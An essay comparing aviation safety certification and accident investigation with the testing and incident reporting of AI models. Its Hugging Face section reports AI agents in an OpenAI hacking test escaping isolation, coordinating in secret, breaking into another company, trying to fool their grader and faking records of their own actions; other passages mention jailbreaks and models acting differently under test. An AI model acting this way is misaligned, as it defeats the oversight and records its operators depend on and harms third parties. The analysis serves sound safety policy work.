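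Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could suppress or soften findings awkward for the AI industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, also expects that treating model safety as a national security matter will mean more secrecy.

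Others think that being closer to the president could give the centre more prominence and money. The September request gives this view some support, because it showed that developers take the White House seriously. A centre with White House backing might therefore get earlier and fuller access to models than a neglected office in the Commerce Department. The FAA is not isolated from politics either, since it belongs to the Department of Transportation, and President Trump announced the grounding of the 737 MAX in 2019.

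The FAA applies published rules and its certificates are public decisions, so another authority can ask how a design met a particular requirement. The US centre has no pass mark for a model, so a foreign government could not easily tell whether politics had influenced a result. Political backing would strengthen the centre, but it would make the centre's findings more credible abroad only if the centre also published its methods and results. If it published regularly, outsiders could notice when an unfavourable report was missing.

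The UK institute is better funded, and the British government plans to give it another £120 million, according to AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. It has also published unwelcome findings, including an account of unsanctioned behaviour by agents running on Mythos 5. But it has its own conflict of interest, because a developer that dislikes a report can refuse it access to the next model, and the British government wants investment from the same companies.

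The American review may also leave out open-weight models. In August 2026 the White House was completing a process for reviewing advanced models before release, but TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review 'closed' AI models before release* (2026) reports that it would apply only to closed models. Foreign institutes can test open-weight models themselves once they are public, but by then it is too late to prevent their release.

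### The partnership between the UK and Canada

On 13 October 2026, the UK and Canada renewed their 2024 partnership on AI security, which has some elements of an aviation agreement. The two governments plan to develop compatible standards so that each can recognise suitable AI security practices. They will share information on risks, and their institutes will regularly exchange findings on what frontier models can do and how to test them. They will also explore staff exchanges and coordinated evaluations, according to the Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026).

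Shared technical work, including staff exchanges, is a sensible place to start. The FAA and EASA built trust through years of such work before they relied heavily on each other. Staff exchanges would be especially useful to Canada's institute, which has no documented model runs in the Network's joint exercises. A Canadian who has worked on a British test can judge how much confidence its results deserve.

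The partnership does not yet commit either country to accept the other's test results, and it does not give Canada access to unreleased models. If the UK tests an American model early, Canada may learn something useful, but only if the developer's terms allow the UK to share it. Canada would then depend on the UK, and the UK depends on developers, which have shown that they listen to the White House.

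Canada and the United Kingdom can share sensitive information through the Five Eyes, their intelligence alliance with the United States, Australia and New Zealand. This could solve part of the problem for Canada, but it would not help most members of the Network, such as Japan, Kenya and Singapore, which are outside the alliance.

### Countries without frontier developers

A country that builds no frontier models can rely on four kinds of evidence, all of them incomplete:

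- Developers' own reports are detailed, but the developer chooses what to include. Anthropic, for example, cites tests by METR, an American research organisation, that support its low estimate of one risk. A foreign government cannot repeat those tests on the same terms.
- Results from the UK institute come from outside the company. They cover only the models it can get, and some remain confidential.
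- Results from the US centre may rest on the best access of all, but the centre has stopped publishing them.
- The country's own tests are the easiest to trust. For a closed model, they usually have to wait until release and use the version with full safeguards.

A government that tests Fable 5.1 learns how the public version responds to its prompts. If the safeguards block a request for help with hacking, the test does not show what Mythos 5.1 would do with the same request. Knowing that could help the government prepare for a theft of the model or a failure of its safeguards.

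A country that relies on another's safety tests still has some leverage as a customer. It could refuse to use a model in hospitals or ministries until the developer supplies the full results of an outside test, including any failures and the methods used to draw out the model's capabilities. Several small countries could make the same demand together and share the cost of checking the results. This would protect the uses that matter most to them, though it would not stop the model's release elsewhere. It would also give developers a commercial reason to provide evidence, which voluntary access does not.

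Another possible answer is a neutral testing site. Dennis Yap suggests Singapore, whose institute has experience from all three of the Network's joint exercises. Its results could be useful to countries that don't want to depend on the United States or China.

But neutrality would not give Singapore access. An American developer that withholds a model from the UK, one of the closest US allies, is unlikely to send it to a site that exists partly to reassure China. Chinese developers would have similar concerns about their unreleased models. The more dangerous a model's abilities, the less either government will want foreign testers to study them. A Singaporean site could do good work on public models, especially open-weight ones, but testers there would probably not get the most sensitive models before release.

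The United States could instead invite specialists from several institutes to a secure American facility, let them run agreed tests on a model and allow them to publish a joint summary. The visitors could check the American results for themselves without the model's weights leaving the country. The review of the 737 MAX worked in much this way, and its members included officials from China. But the FAA invited the foreign members only after two crashes, when most of the world had already stopped relying on its judgement.

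## What tests can prove about an aircraft and about an AI model

A government that trusts the people who ran a safety test still has to decide how much the result proves. The worst failures of a modern airliner are too rare to show up in test flights, so aviation regulators combine tests with engineering analysis and checks on how the manufacturer developed the aircraft. AI evaluators have to rely much more on tests.

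### How a manufacturer shows that an airliner is safe

Engineers start by taking each function of the aircraft, such as braking or measuring airspeed, and asking what would happen if it stopped working, gave wrong results or operated when it shouldn't. Each such event is called a failure condition. The worse its effect, the rarer it must be. The limits below come from the FAA's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024).

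| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest accepted rate per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, or some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | A crew too overloaded to do its job reliably, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion |

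The limit of one in a billion (10⁻⁹) applies to each catastrophic failure condition separately, and not to the aircraft as a whole. British regulators derived it while they were certifying Concorde. They put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share of the risk:

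10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹

These were rough estimates, and today's fleets are much larger. If 5,000 aircraft of one type each flew 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they would fly 450 million hours in total. With 100 catastrophic failure conditions, all exactly at the limit, the type would suffer about 45 catastrophes. Real airliners do far better than this, so the limit cannot be the main thing that keeps them safe. The FAA says its limits are not accident targets. A manufacturer whose calculations meet the limit still does not comply if experience shows that the failure can happen.

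A second major rule is that, with few exceptions, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is. Engineers have to assume that any one part can break on any flight, so airliners have backups for their most important systems.

Backups also let a manufacturer support a claim about events too rare to observe. Suppose a backup can break without anyone noticing and is out of order for one flight hour in 1,000. If the main part fails once in a million hours, the chance of losing both in a given hour is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻⁹. The manufacturer can check the first two figures with tests and service records because both are far larger than one in a billion.

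Multiplying the failure probabilities of two parts works only if the parts fail independently. If the pipes for two hydraulic systems run side by side, one burst tyre could cut both. Engineers therefore look for shared causes of failure, such as fire, lightning, bird strikes and maintenance mistakes, and keep backup systems apart.

A few tests of an aircraft can cover many situations because the physics is known. Airworthiness rules require a wing to withstand 1.5 times the greatest load engineers expect in service. If it does, they don't have to test every lighter load, because they understand how the material responds to force. They separately study fatigue, the damage from repeated loads.

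People are harder to analyse, and the FAA doesn't think anyone can calculate the probability of a crew error. A manufacturer that relies on the pilots must therefore show that they will notice the warning and respond in time. Boeing had assumed that 737 MAX pilots would do so. As a result, a 2020 law led the FAA to put more emphasis on documenting failures and how long pilots take to respond to them.

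### What a clean test result proves

If test flights alone had to prove that a failure was rare enough, they would take far too long. Suppose a system has the same probability *p* of failing in every trial, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which such a clean result would happen only 5% of the time:

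(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

When *p* is small, this gives *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n*, or about 3/*n*. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

To show a failure rate below one per billion hours, testers would need about three billion hours without a failure, which would take a single aircraft about 340,000 years of non-stop flying. The world's airlines made 38 million scheduled flights in 2025. If those flights averaged two and a half hours, all the world's airliners together would need about 32 years to fly enough hours, and they would all have to be of the same type.

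*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, gives a similar calculation for flight software. If a program has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.14 million years for its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would still wait 114 years. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* also concludes that the reliability anyone can claim on scientific grounds is fairly modest.

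The same formula applies to AI evaluations. If a model gets through 300 runs without a failure, its failure rate is probably below 1%. But people use popular models so often that even a rate below 1% could mean a large number of failures.

| Runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures in a billion uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 in 100 | 10 million |
| 3,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 million |
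| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1,000 |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far lower than the figure in the last column, but the test can't rule that figure out. A model that fails once in a million uses will fail about 1,000 times in a billion uses, yet a tester with 300 runs has only a 0.03% chance of seeing a failure. Society could tolerate 1,000 rude replies but not 1,000 sets of working instructions for a biological weapon.

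Automation makes some large tests affordable. Three million runs would cost $30,000 at one cent per short question, but $30 million at $10 per agent task.

Someone also has to recognise the failures. If a grader catches only a share *s* of them, the bound rises to 3/(*sn*), so a grader that misses half the failures doubles the bound. More runs can make up for random misses, but they don't help if the grader always misses the same kind of failure, such as harmful replies that begin with a warning. And if a grader wrongly flags 1% of three million replies, people have to check 30,000 false alarms.

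The formula also assumes that the test runs resemble real use. This is often false for AI, because some users deliberately look for failures. Random test prompts might hit on a particular jailbreak once in ten million attempts, but a person who has learned it from a website may succeed almost every time. Evaluators then need to know how much skill and time it takes to find a jailbreak, which an average failure rate doesn't measure. Aviation is little help here, because software safety standards have traditionally left out deliberate attacks, as Graydon and Holloway point out in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*.

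If the developer fixes a failure by retraining the model, the result is a new model, and strictly the testers should start counting again. An alternative is to predict the new failure rate from the rate of past improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data on six programs from which researchers had removed one bug after another. They assumed each program would keep improving at the same pace until it was reliable enough for flight. Even on that assumption, finding the last bug would have taken between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

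### How regulators approve software they can't fully test

Software fails because someone made a mistake in the requirements, the design or the code, not because it wears out, so an identical backup contains the same mistake. One possible remedy is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the output that most versions agree on.

Butler and Finelli show how much the benefit of running several versions of a program depends on the versions failing independently. In their example, each version runs once a second and fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, at least two versions will fail together about once in 100 million hours. If they aren't, this could happen as often as about once in 100 hours. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and failed together much more often than they would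 have if their failures were independent.

The same doubt applies to layers of safeguards around an AI model. Suppose a model answers one harmful request in 1,000, and a filter misses one harmful answer in 1,000. If the two fail independently, about one harmful request in a million gets through. If the filter is a similar model and the same trick works on both, the figure could be close to one in 1,000. A developer that claims the lower figure should have to show that the layers fail independently.

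The FAA accepts that testers can't check every state of a complex system, either because the states can't all be listed or because there are too many to test. For such systems it relies on development assurance, which means strict control over how the developer specifies, writes and checks the product. The usual guidance for software is DO-178C. According to the FAA's *AC 20-115D*, DO-178C sets objectives for the work, describes activities that can meet them and lists the evidence a developer should produce.

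Rushby (2011), in *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, explains that the previous edition, DO-178B, set more objectives for software whose failure would be more dangerous. Software that could cause a catastrophe had to meet all 66 objectives, compared with 65 for hazardous failures, 57 for major ones and 28 for minor ones. People outside the development team had to carry out some of the checks, and developers had to trace each requirement to the code and the tests.

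For the most critical software, tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For example, if a program allows reverse thrust only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has pulled a lever, the tests must show that it blocks reverse thrust when either condition is not met. Because the developer derives these tests from the requirements, they also reveal code that does not correspond to any requirement.

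Rushby finds it puzzling that software whose failure could be catastrophic has to meet only one more objective than software whose failure could be hazardous, even though the accepted failure rate is 100 times lower. The objectives are also about whether the program is correct, while the limits are about how often it fails. To connect the two, he discusses estimating the probability that a program is perfect, meaning that it will never cause a safety failure. More checking raises that probability. If experts put the chance of a dangerous flaw at one in 1,000, and tests show that a flawed program would fail at most once in a million hours, the overall failure rate is at most once in a billion hours.

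The one-in-1,000 figure is a judgement that nobody can check directly. This approach wouldn't work for today's AI models, because evaluators already know that the models sometimes fail, so their probability of perfection is zero.

Rushby wrote in 2011 that nobody had blamed a software error for a crash in passenger service. The 737 MAX crashes came later, and the main fault was in what Boeing had designed the software to do. A program can meet its requirements exactly and still be dangerous. The crashes fit Rushby's observation that most software errors begin in the requirements.

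Aviation software has a good safety record, but that doesn't prove that standards such as DO-178C are the reason. Graydon and Holloway found little evidence either way. Careful companies might follow the standards and write safe software even if the standards had no effect. Some participants in a workshop they organised in 2014 thought the best teams would keep building safe systems if the standards disappeared. Rushby thinks the standards are effective, but also credits thorough accident investigations, experienced suppliers and the industry's slow pace of change. An AI regulator that copied DO-178C might therefore miss some of what makes aviation software safe.

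### What is missing for AI models

Researchers have no accepted theory of how AI models fail. An aircraft engineer can go through the parts of a system and work out what happens if each one breaks. A model's behaviour depends on billions of numbers set during training, and no line of code makes it refuse a request for help with a weapon. Researchers can explain some behaviours by studying a model's internal workings, but they can't yet produce a complete list of failure conditions, so evaluators don't know whether they have tested for the worst ones.

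AI evaluators also have no equivalent of the wing test. A model that refuses a harmful request in plain English may comply with the same request in another language or as part of a story. It may also solve a hard problem and then fail at an easier one, so good performance under difficult conditions does not guarantee the same under normal ones.

Results also depend on elicitation, as the reading test in the Network's pilot showed. After release, users may find better instructions or connect the model to tools that the evaluators never tried. According to the guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, hosting companies can also run the same model in ways that materially change its abilities. Aviation regulators avoid this problem by certifying software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine. But one AI model may be part of both a hospital's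 booking system and a criminal's hacking agent, and evaluators learn little about either by testing the model alone.

An aircraft also has a defined range of use. The flight manual sets limits on speed, altitude and weight, and the safety analysis assumes that crews and mechanics follow approved procedures. The developer of a general-purpose model can write terms of use but can't list everything people will do with the model. Even tests that try to imitate real work are limited. In the agent exercise by UK AISI and eight other members of the Network, there were few public tests for agents, so the institutes had to create some tasks by rewriting chatbot questions as instructions.

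The 2026 International AI Safety Report found that current evaluations often fail to predict how AI models perform in the real world, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the AI policy site of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). More than 100 experts wrote the report, with support from more than 30 countries and international organisations. Scores can be too high, for instance if a model saw the questions during training, or the test may differ too much from real use. A model may also behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

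Evaluations are still good at showing that a model can do something. If an agent breaks into a test computer once without help or cheating, that proves it can. A failure proves much less, because the agent might have succeeded with a better prompt or another tool. Safety claims usually require showing that a model can't or won't do something, which is harder.

### Years for an aircraft, weeks for a model

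Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012, and the FAA took until March 2017 to approve it, even though it was a new version of an existing aircraft. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra within days of that. A developer that released a model every three months would release about 20 in the five years it took to certify the 737 MAX.

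The comparison is a little unfair to AI developers, because the five years include much of the work of designing and building the aircraft, and developers also start work on a model long before they release it. More time doesn't guarantee better evidence, as the 737 MAX showed.

The faster pace of AI development makes it harder to reuse evidence from earlier tests. When a manufacturer modifies an aircraft, it examines which parts of the old safety assessment still apply. A new radio doesn't usually call for a new analysis of the brakes. Retraining an AI model can affect behaviour that the developer didn't mean to change, so tests of the old version are only a rough guide to the new one. Evaluators can repeat automated tests in hours or days, but studies of how much a model helps people with laboratory work take longer.

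Standards also take time to write. DO-178B appeared in 1992, and DO-178C followed in December 2011 (Holloway, 2015, *Explicate ’78*). Rushby thinks this slow process suits aviation because new generations of aircraft arrive only every 10 or 20 years. If the Network took two years to agree on a test for AI agents, a developer that releases a new model every three months would release eight in that time. A standard that describes what developers must show would last longer than one that prescribes particular tests.

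### Safety cases, staged release and monitoring

AI developers can fairly reply that aviation regulators also approve software without exhaustive testing. Three methods might allow something similar for AI models, but each would need evidence that developers can't yet fully provide.

Graydon and Holloway define a safety case as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a particular use and setting. It states what the developer claims, what evidence supports the claim and how the two connect. A standard such as DO-178C leaves much of this reasoning unstated, and Holloway has tried to reconstruct it. Because a safety case can be fitted to a single system, it may suit a new technology better than a standard written for older products.

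A developer could argue, for example, that its model lacks a dangerous ability. This avoids much of the problem of rare failures, because a model that doesn't know how to make a pathogen more infectious is unlikely to explain it even once in a million attempts. To support the claim, skilled testers would have to test a version without safeguards, using the best available tools. The model should fail even at tasks much easier than the dangerous one, which would leave a margin for tricks that users discover later. Such a test is the closest AI equivalent to putting heavier loads on a wing than it will meet in service.

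The argument no longer works once a model has the ability, and the developer must then argue that its safeguards are strong enough. It would have to show how long skilled attackers need to get past them, whether one trick defeats several layers, and how quickly the developer can fix a weakness.

A safety case also depends on the quality of its reviewers. In 2006, a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Rushby reports that an independent review found the document worthless. Reviewers of an AI safety case would need access to the developer's evidence, enough expertise to find weak points in the argument and the authority to reject it.

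Another method is to release a product in stages. In 1985 the FAA began to let some twin-engine airliners fly up to 120 minutes from the nearest suitable airport, instead of the usual 60. It raised the limit to 180 minutes in 1988 for aircraft whose engines had proved reliable enough. An AI developer could likewise start with a small group of users and add more as evidence accumulates.

Suppose 1,000 users each make 100 requests a day for 30 days, and the model never fails. From those three million requests, the developer can put the failure rate below one in a million. If it then opens the model to ten million people with the same habits, they will make a billion requests a day, and up to 1,000 of those could still fail. Staged release is therefore a good way to find common problems, and rarer ones if their harm is small or reversible, but not to rule out a catastrophe.

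The early users would also have to resemble the later ones. The vetted users of Mythos 5.1, for example, are much less likely than the general public to attempt a crime with it, so a month without incidents among them is weak evidence about misuse after a wider release. The developer would also have to be able to return to the previous stage of release, which is impossible once it has published a model's weights.

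Monitoring a model in use could give AI an advantage over aviation. A service with a billion uses a day accumulates operating experience far faster than the world's airlines, so its developer could measure failure rates that aviation regulators can only calculate. The OECD site's article also recommends testing throughout a system's life. But the developer can measure only the failures it notices, and users who complain about a wrong invoice will not report that the model helped them with a weapon.

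Aviation safety analysis includes warning systems. If a failure would be catastrophic without a warning, the FAA requires the chance that the failure occurs and the warning also fails to be about one in a billion per hour or less. An AI developer would similarly have to show how often its monitoring misses a dangerous conversation. It could measure this by hiding known examples among real conversations and counting how many the system catches, though it would learn little about kinds of misuse nobody has thought of.

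The developer would also have to act before the harm is done. It can stop an agent halfway through a long attack on a computer network, but closing a user's account won't retrieve weapon instructions the user has already copied.

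## Incident reporting and no-blame investigation

Monitoring can reveal that an aircraft or an AI model has failed, but other companies and countries learn from the failure only if someone reports it and finds out why it happened. In aviation, countries investigate accidents under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, and pilots, controllers and mechanics report near misses confidentially. AI has neither system in full, and the July 2026 attack on the company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is the best test so far of what takes their place.

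### How countries investigate an air accident

The country where an aircraft crashes must open an investigation, though it can hand the work to another country. The country of the crash must quickly notify the countries where the aircraft was registered, designed and built, and the operator's country. It must also notify ICAO for all but the smallest aircraft. If an airliner designed and built in Brazil, registered in Ireland and flown by a Kenyan airline crashed in Portugal, Portugal would lead the inquiry and notify Brazil, Ireland and Kenya.

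Each of those states can send a representative, who may bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. The representatives can examine the wreckage, see all the relevant evidence and suggest questions for witnesses. A country whose citizens died has weaker rights. According to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*, its expert can visit the scene, see the facts that the lead country releases and receive the final report. IFALPA's *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance* explains that if the country where the crash happens is outside the convention and doesn't want to investigate, the state of registry or another state involved should do so, alone if necessary.

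Annex 13 also sets a timetable:

- Within 30 days, the investigators send the other states a preliminary report. If the accident attracts a lot of public attention, they should publish one too.
- The other states have 60 days to comment on the draft of the final report.
- The investigators publish the final report within 12 months if they can. If not, they issue a progress statement on each anniversary of the accident.
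- An authority that receives a safety recommendation from another country has 90 days to say what it will do about it, or why it will do nothing.

SKYbrary's *Introduction to Accident Investigation* quotes Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which makes "the prevention of accidents and incidents" the sole objective of an investigation. The investigation must be separate from any court case or disciplinary action. A country may release cockpit recordings and witness statements for other purposes only if it decides that the benefit outweighs the harm to future investigations. In the United States, the law also keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of lawsuits for damages. These rules make it easier for a pilot or an engineer to admit a mistake.

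A no-blame investigation can still find that a manager ignored a warning, because that finding may help prevent the next accident. It also does not rule out punishment, since prosecutors can gather their own evidence. In 2021 the US Justice Department charged Boeing with conspiring to defraud the FAA over the 737 MAX.

Countries often fail to publish accident reports, and in IATA's count for 2019–2023 more than a third were missing. Some authorities have few investigators, and some governments may not want to publish criticism of a national airline. Annex 13 has no penalty for a country that never publishes a report. CAPA notes that in October 2026 IATA was still asking countries to comply better with accident reporting rules.

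### Confidential reports of near misses

On 1 December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain near Dulles airport, outside Washington, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had descended too early on the approach. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

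The FAA responded with a programme for reporting such events, but pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 it handed the work to NASA, which does not regulate airlines. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2026) compares incident reporting in nine American industries and calls NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) the "gold standard" for voluntary reporting to a body that isn't a regulator. It adds that regulators sometimes have a reason not to ask for reports, because a long list of incidents can make them look bad.

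NASA's analysts read each report and may phone the reporter for details. They then remove names and other identifying information. They publish many of the reports in a database and alert the FAA or others to urgent hazards.

The FAA may not use these reports to punish anyone. It could still learn of the same violation in another way, for example from radar data. In that case it will not fine the reporter or suspend the licence if:

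- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person is unfit to hold a licence;
- the FAA has found no other violation by that person in the previous five years;
- the person sent the report within ten days.

The FAA can still record the violation. The system does not cover accidents or crimes, and NASA passes reports of them to the authorities with the reporter's name attached.

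NASA has received more than two million reports since 1976, and recently about 100,000 a year, which shows that a modest promise of protection can bring in a great deal of information. The figures don't measure how often things go wrong, because reporting is voluntary and many people report partly to protect their licences.

### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and data. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well two of its models could hack: GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market, and a research model that it did not plan to release. In the test, ExploitGym, an agent must break into a piece of software through a particular flaw. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents at once and meant to keep them apart from one another and off the internet.

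The agents got around both restrictions through a service that supplied them with software. They used it to leave one another messages and to reach the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. They used login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to copy four private collections of code.

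| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Agents in training start leaving one another messages and get onto the internet without permission. A team at OpenAI notices some of this. |
| 27 June | After a security alert, OpenAI's staff find agents using a message board during a test. They decide that the test can continue. |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have taken control of the software service, and shuts the service down. |
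| 7 July | OpenAI restarts the hacking tests with new restrictions. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing who is behind it. |
| 19–20 July | OpenAI notices suspicious activity, connects it to the attack and tells Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI makes its role public. |

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August. In it, OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a faster response, and that incident leaders did not grasp the importance of the messages between agents. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported more bluntly that OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several warnings.

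Hugging Face found the attack on its systems before OpenAI did. It contained the intrusion and reported it to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Luck may have helped, because many of the agents stopped running early on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish.

### An investigation by invitation

OpenAI investigated the breach itself and hired outside advisers, including the security company CrowdStrike, to check its main findings. It also invited METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. Two METR employees and Redwood's chief scientist, Ryan Greenblatt, spent six days at OpenAI's offices over three visits.

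OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions, including which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI suggested the question of whether the test itself had contributed. The investigators did not examine OpenAI's safeguards, how it had handled the incident, its planned repairs or how training had produced the behaviour. They also left out the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued until 19 July.

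A day before the agreement, METR published its view of what a thorough inquiry needs. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR said investigators should be able to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents. Such work could take weeks or months.

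OpenAI gave METR the agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' reasoning, and nine OpenAI researchers answered questions at length. But the investigators could not run the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents. OpenAI had blocked access to it after the incident and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a serious loss because investigators can often rerun an AI model under similar conditions, which they can't do with an aircraft crash.

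| | Annex 13 inquiry | METR and Redwood's inquiry |
|---|---|---|
| Decision to investigate | A legal duty of the country where the accident happened | OpenAI's choice |
| Questions | The investigators decide | Seven, agreed with OpenAI |
| Governments taking part | Up to five or more, each with access to the evidence | None |
| Evidence | Investigators take charge of wreckage and recorders | OpenAI supplied records on request |
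| Final text | Other states can comment, but the investigators decide | OpenAI could remove any non-public information except the terms of the inquiry |
| Publication | Final report within 12 months if possible | 44 days after the attack ended |
| Recommendations | An answer within 90 days | None required |

METR took no fee but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models for its analysis. It says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise. The report also says that METR's work depends on good relations with AI companies, and that the investigators worried companies might not invite outsiders after the next incident. They say this affected some of their decisions about the text, though they stand by their findings. An accident investigator with legal powers doesn't need an invitation and so has much less reason to worry about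 this.

Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that the public would be furious if a manufacturer limited the inquiry into a plane crash in this way (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI’s reports on its AI agents’ attack on Hugging Face*). He is right about the scope, because a no-blame crash inquiry would normally examine the operator's decisions. Here that would include the decision on 27 June to let the test continue. OpenAI's own report describes that decision, but METR and Redwood had no mandate to ask why staff made it.

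METR and Redwood's inquiry was still useful. They concluded that the agents had broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scoring worked, not to steal the answers, as it had first seemed. Many of the tasks were impossible, and the agents had already found a way to generate the codes that counted as proof of success. But they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and catch them, so they looked for ways to deceive it. A company that knew this would protect its records as well as hide its answers better, which it might not do if it thought the motive was theft.

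OpenAI deserves some credit for improving the inquiry during its course. It planned a two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice, and it increased the number of transcripts from about 285 to about 1,300 after they pointed out gaps. The result came out much sooner than most final reports on air crashes.

### Evidence that an agent can change

Aircraft do not tamper with their flight recorders, but the agents at OpenAI spent much effort on ways to edit or fake the records of their own actions. METR estimates that about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked commands. All the cases it found were small experiments that were easy to spot, but it couldn't rule out more successful tampering. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained enough control of the company's systems that they could have changed the board fairly easily.

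There was also far too much material for three people to read, so they relied on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, to search the transcripts. These agents made mistakes. One overlooked a large amount of data, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described how an agent had submitted malicious code under a harmless label, but did not make clear that this was deceptive. METR saw no sign that the model had lied to protect the other agents, but was not confident it would have noticed.

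People investigating AI incidents need the equivalent of a flight recorder, with logs that the agents can't alter. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and details of the tools an agent used, and give them to investigators on request. According to METR's *Updates*, in October 2026 a METR employee and a Redwood employee reported finding several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring of its agents during three weeks of attempts to defeat it.

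### Rules for reporting AI incidents

Wei and Heim found that, as of November 2025, only China, the EU, California and South Korea had mandatory incident reporting designed for general-purpose AI. China's rule covers illegal content more than accidents. The EU and California rules are closer to those in aviation. The United States has added voluntary federal guidance.

| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Near misses |
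|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | National authorities | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the most disruptive incidents | No |
| EU AI Act, most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; the code of practice suggests 2 to 15 days | No |
| California's SB 53 | The state's emergency office | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | Only some |
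| US federal practices, October 2026 (voluntary) | The US centre and the National Security Agency | None | Yes |

The EU's code of practice gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, counted from when they learn that their model was involved. OpenAI learned this on 20 July and went public the next day, so the rule would not have sped up the disclosure. A duty to report near misses might have done so. OpenAI's staff traced the suspicious activity to the agents on 27 June. If the company had had to report that within five days, a regulator would have known by 2 July, nine days before the attack on Hugging Face. To prevent the attack, the regulator would still have had to understand the warning better than OpenAI did.

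California's law covers loss of control that injures or kills someone, which did not happen in the July breach. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to evade controls, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could argue at length about whether the breach met that condition.

On 9 October 2026 President Trump's new AI task force said that developers must report security incidents involving their models. A week later the US centre, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency published ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in training and testing. According to The Vanguard USA, the practices concern a "control incident", in which agents take significant actions without instruction that undermine the operator's controls. The three bodies ask companies to share such incidents and near misses with the government,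 and to preserve the model and its test environment for investigators, much as Annex 13 protects wreckage. It is unclear which law would allow the task force to require reporting. A Senate bill would require large suppliers of AI to the Pentagon to report security incidents within 72 hours, but would not cover other developers.

In October, about 400 scientists called for a register of serious security incidents. Aviation has something similar, since ICAO collects accident data from countries. A register would help most when several companies have the same weakness, as they probably do with agents that escape from tests. But it would contain only what countries and companies choose or are required to report, and in aviation some reports are missing even though they are required. Lawrence Wong's proposed pilot among interested countries would be an easier way to find out which information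 governments are willing to exchange.

### Whether companies would report

AI companies have disclosed some incidents without special legal protection, but the Hugging Face case is weak evidence that they would usually do so. By the time OpenAI came forward, the victim had already published its account and gone to the police. OpenAI did not give a full account of the May and June warnings until August, after the attack had drawn public attention to its tests.

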